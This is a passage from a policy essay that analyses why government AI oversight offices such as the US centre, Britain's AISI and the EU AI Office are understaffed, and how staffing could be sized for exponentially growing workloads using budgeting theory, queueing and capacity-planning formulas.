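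Suppose Congress gives the centre $10 million again. If the country needs an equipped centre, which costs $84 million, the centre would be $74 million short. The administration's request would account for $56 million of that gap and Congress for the other $18 million. If the country needs only the limited centre, at $26 million, the request was sufficient and Congress would be responsible for the whole $16 million gap. So the blame depends partly on how much the centre is supposed to do, which is a political question. The $56 million also doesn't measure only forecasting error, since an administration can ask for less than it thinks the work will cost.

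The administration also had ways to find money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can reallocate about 70% of a research account of about $1.1 billion. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $26 million would take about 1.4% of that flexible money, and raising it to $84 million about 9%. Other laboratories would lose funding, so choosing to leave the money where it was could have been reasonable, and a better workload forecast would not necessarily have changed that choice.

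### Last year's sum plus a little

In the 1960s the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that officials have too little time to reconsider a whole budget every year. They take last year's sum as a base and argue about small changes. This is budgetary incrementalism. With Otto Davis and Michael Dempster, Wildavsky turned it into two rules, which fitted the budgets of many American civilian agencies well. An agency asks for a roughly constant multiple, β, of what it got last year, and Congress grants a roughly constant share, α, of what the agency asks for. Ignoring random variation,

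this year's budget = αβ × last year's budget.

If an agency asks for 10% more each year and Congress grants 95% of the request, the budget grows exponentially, at 4.5% a year. *Budgets Explode During Crises, But Follow a Steady Exponential Growth Pattern Otherwise*, which summarises a study of US spending from 1791 to 2010, makes the same point about incremental budgeting in general. For an oversight office, 4.5% a year is too slow, because $10 million would take about 48 years to become $84 million.

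The pattern is not evidence that anyone plans it. *Bases of Budgetary Incrementalism* (Wanat, 2014), a 1970s essay dated here by its online release, found that the correlations behind the theory of incrementalism cannot prove that agencies and Congress play a bargaining game. Wanat separates mandatory requests, which cover unavoidable costs such as legally required pay rises, from requests for new programmes. Congress treats the two differently, and small mandatory increases every year can produce much of the pattern by themselves.

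NIST's 2025 budget request would have looked incremental to someone who saw only the total. The request included $26 million for inflation in its research account and $61.6 million for new programmes. Because NIST also planned to drop local projects, the whole account would have risen by only 2.3%, even though its AI budget would have more than doubled.

Incrementalism describes the centre's three identical appropriations fairly well, although it predicts at least slow growth. It fits Britain poorly, because the government went from nothing to £100 million in 2023 and announced another £120 million three years later.

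### Long calm and sudden jumps

The usual alternative is punctuated budgeting, a theory by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner. They argue that because politicians can attend to only a few problems at a time, warnings about the others have little effect until a problem becomes too serious to neglect, and then policy changes a great deal at once.

The two theories imply different patterns of budget changes. If budgets moved through many small, independent adjustments, the yearly percentage changes would form a bell curve. With a standard deviation of five percentage points, a change 20 points from the average would occur about once in 16,000 budgets. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that uneven attention produces a taller peak and much longer tails. Most budgets hardly change, a few change enormously, and moderate changes are rarer than in a bell curve. Both their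 simulations and actual US budgets show this pattern.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same long-tailed pattern in other countries' budgets. They attribute its general shape to how people and organisations process information, and differences in its size to each country's institutions. The exact formula is less certain, but the theory needs only the long tails. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom worked on the 2009 paper, warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* against identifying the formula from a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic scales.

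Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects AI policy to develop in the same way, slowly and with short bursts of lawmaking. Bullock, speaking to Transformer, credited the idea to Caleb Watney of Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. Nothing may happen for a while, Bullock said, until capabilities rise and something frightens or hurts people, and then there might be sudden interest in "beefing up" the centre.

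The summer's break-ins were that kind of event, but the jump in funding has not come, even though, according to ABC News, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Bullock may still be right, because a budget takes more than a year to prepare and pass. A scare can also strengthen organisations other than the centre. The executive order of June 2026, which followed the alarm over Mythos, gave the leading role in testing to the NSA and other agencies, and in September President Trump asked AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing".

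If the theory is right, an office may get much more money with a weak forecast just after a scare than with an accurate one during a quiet period, when it may get none.

### Hiring, early duties and bad management

Slow hiring delays capacity. Even with its fees in place, the FDA had to recruit more than two people to increase its staff by one. In its 2025 request, NIST assumed that each new AI post would be vacant for an average of a quarter of its first year, so 44 posts would provide the equivalent of 33 full-time workers. That assumption looks optimistic compared with the EU's search for a lead scientific adviser, which was still unfinished nine months after applications closed.

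But hiring doesn't explain why the American centre stayed so small. AISI pays its staff about as much as the top of the ordinary federal scale, and it tripled its technical team. In NIST's plan, pay and benefits for the new staff also made up only about $5.7 million of the $47.7 million, while research contracts and grants made up $27.5 million.

The EU had problems with both funding and recruitment, so it is impossible to say how many posts the Commission would have filled with a larger budget. Fixed legal dates made the delay more serious because the Office's duties began whether or not it had the staff. New York is the clearest example of duties that came before staff. The city passed its hiring law without paying for new expertise, and complaints never grew enough to cause a shortage by themselves.

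The vulnerability database needs a sixth explanation, bad management. The database lost about half its funding, but the analysts stopped work because NIST was too slow to replace their contract. New York had a similar problem. The department didn't use its own enforcement procedure or the technical advice another city office had agreed to provide.

METR still can't reliably measure the longest tasks that the best models complete, even though it is no longer short of money. That makes it the case that comes closest to fitting the forecasting explanation, but METR can hardly have overlooked exponential growth, because it publishes the best-known estimate of how fast those tasks are lengthening. AISI has the same measurement problem and also measures the trend itself. Both need longer tests, and experts need time to build and attempt them regardless of funding.

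### The missing straight-line plan

There seems to be no published staffing plan, from any of the eight cases, that forecasts the workload as a straight line. The nearest thing is a row of targets in NIST's 2025 request. With the extra money, NIST would use its new testing systems to evaluate the following numbers of benchmarks, or standard tests:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
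| NIST's target | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| The same start, doubling yearly | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |

The target rises by two or three a year, so its growth rate falls from 67% to 20%. The target is a promise of output, not a forecast of incoming work, so it doesn't show that NIST extrapolated demand linearly. NIST may have expected the need to double every year and promised only what it could deliver. Its 44 posts were a single increase, and the request included no plans for further hiring.

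Other plans for the centre are flat. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million every year until 2032, and the Institute for Progress's $84 million plan doesn't allow for growth. A House rule capped the amount in H.R. 9363, which explains the flat sum better than an expectation of no growth would. FedScoop quotes the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, saying that the centre will need "closer to $100 million a year".

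Exponential growth bias in these offices has been inferred from experiments on other people, and nobody has shown it in the offices' own plans. It may still affect ministers and budget committees, who rarely publish the reasoning behind their budget figures, but it has the least direct evidence of the five explanations. Refused, missing and capped requests explain much more of the American shortage, and duties that began before the staff arrived explain much of the European one.

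### The case for keeping oversight small

Some people want a small office rather than seeing it as a failure. Kevin Frazier argues in The Fulcrum's *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* that lawmakers' "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing, leads them to pass shortsighted laws. Mistakes in AI law could last for a long time. Mandatory tests can also delay useful products, and the delay does more harm if companies in other countries don't have to wait. The economic and geopolitical downsides of acting alone have kept the European Commission's members from deciding whether to regulate AI more strictly, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarises.

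This is a good argument against hasty rules but a weaker one against testers, who can study a model without delaying it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while they build up their ability to act later. Support for more staff also extends beyond people who want more regulation. The headline of a 2026 article in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, sums up the article's view of the centre: *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources*.

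Advocates of small government could answer that testers don't stay neutral for long, because an office that finds dangers will create pressure for rules and its managers will have a reason to look for more work. That risk is real, but a government without testers may still intervene. In 2026 the American government blocked two Anthropic models and delayed one from OpenAI, with little involvement from its testing centre. Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress.

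The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if the centre received the same share of government spending as Britain's does. This is a poor guide to the right budget, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a larger government. The $84 million estimate is much more useful because it adds up the costs of particular tasks, so someone who wants to keep oversight small can say which tasks to drop.

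### Staff, authority and access

Others doubt that more staff would help much without more authority. Transformer points out that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found but none that the American centre found. Like the American centre, AISI has no power to regulate companies, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI also has far more money and staff than the American centre, so the comparison can't show whether resources or political influence made the difference.

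By contrast, the EU has strong powers but few people to use them. More staff would help it check what companies declare about themselves, but would not settle whether the law covers the break-in at Hugging Face. New York's department also had legal authority but hardly used it.

Lack of access is a more immediate limit on what extra staff can do. Doubling the number of testers doesn't help if a company refuses to hand over its model, and an evaluator inside a company learns little from employees it isn't allowed to question. Losing access would hurt AISI and METR more than losing a few staff positions. The EU's AI Office can order companies to open their models to its experts, so it would probably gain more from another hire than from another legal power.

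The FDA had both authority and staff after 1992, and its authority over drug sales helped to pay for the staff.

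## How oversight could be sized for growth

The FDA turns a forecast of its workload into a number of posts every year. An AI office could start with one line of arithmetic:

staff = cases × share examined × hours per case ÷ productive hours per person.

Suppose an office examines every general-purpose model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 calculations in training, once a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 77 such models by the end of 2026. If each examination takes 655 hours and each reviewer has 1,400 hours a year after leave, training and meetings, the office needs 77 × 655 ÷ 1,400, or about 36 reviewers. The 655 hours are an assumption, chosen so that the result matches the 36 people Stan reported in the EU AI Office's safety unit. On the ratios the Institute for Progress uses, the office would also need four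 to six managers and support staff.

The hours needed per examination are the easiest part to get wrong. If a proper examination takes 900 hours, the office needs 50 people, and a manager who budgets for 36 has unintentionally cut the time for each examination by more than a quarter. Research on patent offices suggests that such cuts matter. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on overloaded human review, cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

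### Hiring for the day the staff arrive

A recruit who starts in September has to do September's work. If the workload doubles every D months and new staff take L months to arrive, then

staff to plan for now = staff needed today × 2^(L/D).

If hiring takes nine months and the workload doubles every year, the 36-person office should plan for about 61 people. The table shows how quickly that number rises when hiring is slow or growth is fast.

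| Workload doubles every | 3 months' lead time | 9 months' lead time | 24 months' lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 months | 40 | 50 | 86 |
| 12 months | 43 | 61 | 144 |
| 6 months | 51 | 102 | 576 |

Even 61 people are enough only on the day the recruits start. If the office recruits once a year, the next group arrives twelve months later, when the work requires 121 people. Recruiting smaller groups every quarter avoids most of that shortage.

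The same arithmetic shows when to start hiring. Ryan (2004), in *Capacity Expansion for Random Exponential Demand Growth with Lead Times*, showed that a service provider can guarantee a set level of service by starting each expansion when demand reaches a fixed proportion of capacity. Capacity already on order is included so that managers don't hire twice for the same need. The proportion depends on how erratic the growth is and how much shortage is acceptable. Ignoring both, it is 2^(−L/D), where L is the lead time and D is the time demand takes to double. With a nine-month lead time and demand doubling yearly, the office should start hiring when its staff are busy only 59% of the time.

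### Planning for more than the middle forecast

Nobody knows the doubling time in advance, so the office also has to choose which forecast to staff for. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Let Cu be the cost of having one unit of capacity too few and Co the cost of having one too many. The seller should plan for the percentile

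Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).

If being one reviewer short is four times as bad for the public as having one idle, the office should plan for the 80th percentile of its forecast. Another reviewer is worth hiring as long as the chance of needing them is above 20%. At 20%, four times the chance of needing them equals the 80% chance of not needing them.

Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 models for the end of 2028, with a 95th percentile of 306. A lognormal curve through those two points puts the 80th percentile at about 226. At 655 hours per model, oversight would require 77 people for the median and 106 for the 80th percentile.

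The ratio of four is a political judgement, and it should differ between offices. Reading a minor incident report late does little harm, while missing a danger in a new model could do a great deal. With a ratio of one, an office should plan for median demand, and with a ratio of nine, for the 90th percentile. If an office publishes its ratio, ministers can at least debate that choice directly. In experiments on this problem, people who rely on instinct order too close to the average or follow the last period's demand, and either habit leaves a growing office short of capacity.

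### Random peaks and shared teams

Cases also arrive unevenly. In *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) review the standard rule for this,

s = λ + β√λ,

where s is the number of staff, λ is the number who would be busy on average if no case had to wait, and β sets the quality of service. *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* shows how to derive it from the cost of staff and the cost of delay. With β at 1, roughly one new case in five has to wait.

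For a load of 36, the office needs six spare people, or 17% of the load. For a load of 144, it needs twelve, or 8%. Large teams therefore need proportionally fewer spare staff, which is an argument for pooling. If 27 national authorities each had enough work for four people, each would need six, or 162 in total. A single pool would need about 118. *Regulating AI Agents* describes competition for experts between Brussels and the member states, with Germany's draft law alone calling for 100 posts. Pooling would also reduce that competition. But pooling works badly when cases differ greatly in length, because a two-minute report can get stuck behind a two-month investigation. An office should keep first readings separate from investigations even if it shares everything else.

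The square-root rule assumes that cases arrive independently, but AI incidents often don't. One new scam or one election can produce dozens of reports. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong et al., 2023) found that when cases arrive in bursts like these, spare staff must grow as the load raised to a power between 0.5 and 1. At a power of 0.75, a load of 36 needs 15 spare people instead of six.

For a fast-growing office, though, forecast errors are a bigger problem than random peaks. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* shows that the square-root rule fails when forecast errors outweigh random variation, while the newsvendor rule remains surprisingly accurate. At a load of 36, random variation is about 17%, and AISI's estimate of growth in cyber ability changed by far more than that in three months.

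### How far ahead to build

Staff can arrive a few at a time, but a secure computing facility can't. Manne (1961), in *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth*, asked how much excess capacity to build into a pipeline, steel plant or highway when large plants are cheaper per unit. In the simplest version, demand grows by a fixed amount each year and the cost of a plant rises with its size to the power a. The best number of years to build ahead, T, satisfies

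a = rT ÷ (e^(rT) − 1),

where r is the yearly discount rate. With a at 0.7 and r at 10%, T is almost seven years. With a at 1, so that size brings no savings, T is zero, and the best plan is to add capacity continuously. Manne also found that uncertain growth makes it worth building further ahead.

An office should therefore hire steadily and build ahead only where building larger saves money. Even there, seven years ahead is too far for AI, because chips lose their value much sooner than pipelines and the nuclear plants of the 1970s show the risk of building ahead if growth stops. *A Note on the Deterministic Capacity Problem* records that Srinivasan extended Manne's work from linear to exponential growth. With yearly doubling and the numbers above, that version has no solution, because each new plant costs so much more than the last that the total discounted cost is infinite.

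### Where hiring runs out

The same thing happens with staff. If the 36-person office doubled every year for five years, it would have 1,152 people, about eight times the EU AI Office's staff. If it grew by 20% a year over the same period while its workload doubled annually, it would have 90 people. Each year, it would have to cut either the hours it spends per case or the share of cases it examines by 40%. After five years, it could spend 8% as much staff time on the average case as it does today.

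Naito proves that a workload growing at a compound rate always overtakes capacity that grows by a fixed amount, and shows how little a single large improvement helps. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity delays the point at which it is overtaken by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the work delays it by 11.4 years. If the workload doubles every year, these delays fall to one year and 4.3 years. Cutting the growth rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles whatever time is left, so slowing growth helps much more in the long run than cutting the workload once.

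| Remedy | What it changes | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and random sampling | Share examined in full | A rare, serious case gets no attention |
| AI-assisted review | Hours per case | Nobody notices the software's mistakes |
| Fees or budgets indexed to workload | Money for staff | The money lags, or politicians override the index |
| Triggers for extra staff | Lead time | The money arrives but the candidates don't |
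| Reserve experts | Lead time and peaks | They have conflicts of interest, or every office needs them at once |
| Duties placed on developers | Hours per case | Companies' own accounts are wrong |
| Slower release | Number of cases | Work waits, or companies use the models internally |

### Triage with a random check

Suppose an office receives 10,000 incident reports a year and a full examination takes six hours. Examining every report would take 43 people. If staff instead read each report for ten minutes, then fully examined only the most worrying 5% and a random sample of 384 from the rest, the office would need five people.

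The sample shows what triage misses. To estimate a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an office needs about

1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

cases. For a share near 10% and a margin of three percentage points, that is 384, whether 10,000 reports arrive or 320,000. Even if none of the 384 turned out to be serious, there could still be about 74 serious reports among the 9,500 that triage set aside.

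Triage doesn't stop the workload from growing either. After five doublings, the random sample would still take less than two people, but the first readings would take 38 and the worrying reports 69. The office would have to set a stricter threshold for a full examination or let software do the first reading.

### AI-assisted review

Software could save far more time than triage, but the part of the work that stays with people limits the gain. If AI does 70% of an examination ten times as fast, the hours fall to 37% of what they were, which offsets 17 months of growth if the workload doubles every year. If AI did that part instantly, it would offset only 21 months.

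Naito treats AI assistance as a limited gain of this kind and argues that a person who is accountable for a decision must also verify the AI's checks. This probably overestimates the hours reviewers will need, since the 30% left to people can shrink as models improve. If better tools halved the hours per case every year, a fixed staff could keep up with a workload that doubled every year. AI assistance is the only remedy that could plausibly improve as fast as the systems it is meant to check. Reviewers also don't have to repeat every check, because they can estimate the software's error rate from a random sample of the cases it cleared.

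But more capable AI also creates more to oversee. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Automating AI research can widen or narrow this gap, and companies may leave new oversight capacity unused to save money or time. A model may also share blind spots with the model it reviews, so an office should use reviewing models from more than one developer. It should also avoid long contracts for work that software may soon do. Pak and Pornsalnuwat (2004), in *The Effect of Technological Improvement on Capacity Expansion for Uncertain Exponential Demand*, studied a provider that, like such an office, must add capacity now without knowing how much cheaper new technology will make it later.

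### Money and people that follow the workload

An indexed budget rises automatically with a published measure of work. The FDA's formula is the best precedent, but drug work grows slowly, and a delay between counting the work and receiving the money would matter much more with AI. If the budget follows the workload of two years earlier and the workload doubles every year, the office gets a quarter of the money it needs. The index should therefore use a forecast for the year in which the money arrives, with a later correction for any error. Someone outside the office should do the counting, because its managers would benefit from a higher count.

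Fees also change what companies submit. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a statement of what the patent protects) beyond the fifteenth. Naito reports that after the office introduced such fees in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A fee per AI model would similarly tempt developers to call a new model an update.

Triggers shorten the lead time because lawmakers approve the money before anyone needs it. For example, the office could draw on it once its workload passed 59% of capacity. The Institute for Progress points to an existing source in the United States, the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically has tens of millions of dollars a year and could pay for a surge. The support for triggers comes from mathematical models, such as Ryan's and a later one in *Capacity expansion under a service‐level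 constraint for uncertain demand with lead times* (Marathe and Ryan, 2009), rather than from trials in government offices. A trigger also depends on legislators who want the office to work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make it easier for Congress to supervise agencies but can't make Congress willing to do so.

Reserve experts can arrive faster than permanent staff. If they are always available and cost 1.5 times as much per hour, being one permanent employee short adds only half of that employee's hourly cost. Under the newsvendor rule, the office should then set its permanent staff at the 33rd percentile of the forecast (0.5 ÷ 1.5) instead of the 80th. No real reserve is that dependable, because companies and other governments would want the same people after a major incident. The Institute for Progress calls staff borrowed from other agencies a piecemeal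 solution that would not be enough even for a limited American centre.

### Moving work to developers, or slowing it down

A law can make developers do some of the work by requiring them to run standard tests, keep searchable logs and submit results in one format. The office then checks only some of the submissions. For this to deter cheating, the chance of a check times the fine must exceed what a company gains by cheating. If the office checks one submission in ten and catches every false one it checks, a €15 million fine deters cheating that would gain a company less than €1.5 million. A company racing to release a model could gain much more, so the office should check every submission from frontier developers and a sample of the rest.

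Slower release reduces the number of cases directly. Naito proposes a version in which any institution that AI-written submissions could overwhelm would score them by things it can count, such as length, and cap the total time its reviewers spend. Anyone who exceeded the limits would have to spend their own time waiting for each extra submission, so they couldn't get around the limits with money alone. In Naito's simulation, this delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but most cases lose that advantage if the effect on workload fades within about six years. The inputs are assumptions, so the result is an illustration rather than a forecast.

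The proposal would work better for reports of incidents or software flaws, which anyone can submit, than for frontier models, which come from a few dozen companies. Limits can also meet legal resistance. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 that capped the number of claims applicants could make as of right, then withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

A cap keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but applicants may still face long waits. The average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases finished per period, so an office that finishes 77 models a year and has 40 waiting takes about six months to reach a new one. For frontier models, that delay could hold back useful products. It could also lead companies to keep using their most capable models internally, where a release rule doesn't apply. Slowing releases is the most direct remedy when a model is too dangerous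 to release unexamined, but it is a poor way to make up for a small budget.

### A capital rule for staff

Bank regulators turned the vague aim that banks should be safe into a number that auditors can check. A bank's capital, divided by its assets weighted for risk, must stay above a minimum. An oversight office could publish a similar ratio:

staffing ratio = hours available after the lead time ÷ hours needed then at the 80th percentile of the forecast.

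If the percentage fell below 100%, the office would have to draw on its trigger money or tell the legislature which duties it will drop. Tracking this percentage would be more informative than checking whether a law mentions resources. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores policies partly on whether they specify dedicated funding and require particular expertise. A policy could score well on those criteria while guaranteeing money for only 36 people at an office with enough work for 72.

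The obvious way to cheat is to claim that each case takes fewer hours, much as a bank can look safer by giving its assets lower risk weights. Naito suggests checking for this by planting known errors in the work and seeing whether reviewers still find them. If the staffing ratio is 100% but reviewers miss more planted errors than last year, the office is meeting its target by examining cases less thoroughly.

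### One office from 2026 to 2029

Suppose the 36-person office has just enough staff in December 2026 and needs nine months to hire. Its planners consider three growth rates, which they treat as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles:

- Low growth is 20% a year. The number of models stays flat, but each takes longer to examine.
- Middle growth is 46% a year, Kumar and Manning's median for the number of models in 2027 and 2028, with no change in the hours.
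- High growth is 100% a year. The number of models grows by 46% and the hours per model by 37%.

| People needed at the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low growth | 43 | 52 | 62 |
| Middle growth | 53 | 77 | 112 |
| High growth | 72 | 144 | 288 |
| Staff if the office grows by 40% a year | 50 | 71 | 99 |

The last row uses the recent growth rate of the whole EU AI Office. The April 2025 forecast of model numbers extrapolates from data that end in 2023, so the office should replace it with its own count as soon as it can.

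By September 2027, when the first recruits would arrive, the office will need 41, 48 or 61 people, depending on the scenario. The 80th percentile is about 56. The office has 64% of that number now, with no recruits on the way. If its staff grows by 40% a year, it can reach only 46 by then, ten short of the 56. About 14 reserve experts, each working 130 eight-hour days a year, could fill the gap.

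If growth turns out to be high, even this plan fails by the end of 2028, when 71 people would have the work of 144. The office would then have to examine fewer models in full, and could limit full examinations to new models trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 of these a year through 2028, with a 90% interval from 6 to 35. Even at the longer hours per examination assumed in the high case, 15 examinations would take about 13 people and 35 would take about 31. The rest of the staff could make shorter checks on the other models. A model doesn't become safer when a larger one is built, so the office should still fully examine any smaller model that fails a quick test for dangerous abilities.

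If growth is low, the office has to know when to stop expanding. At the end of 2027 it would have 50 people and enough work for 43. If its planners then put the 80th percentile of growth at 25% a year, the office would need 51 people nine months later. It should therefore hire one more person, replace those who leave, and let the reserve experts go. Wood and co-authors reached a rule of the same form in a model of a plant with a fixed maximum size, where the owner expands to a level S only when capacity is below a lower level s.

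At some point the office should stop hiring, even if its workload keeps growing. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee, 655 hours of examination cost about $164,000. If the office examines the riskiest models first, each further examination is less likely to reveal anything important. Once examining the next model is worth less than $164,000 to the public, the office should give the remaining models a cheaper check instead of hiring more people.
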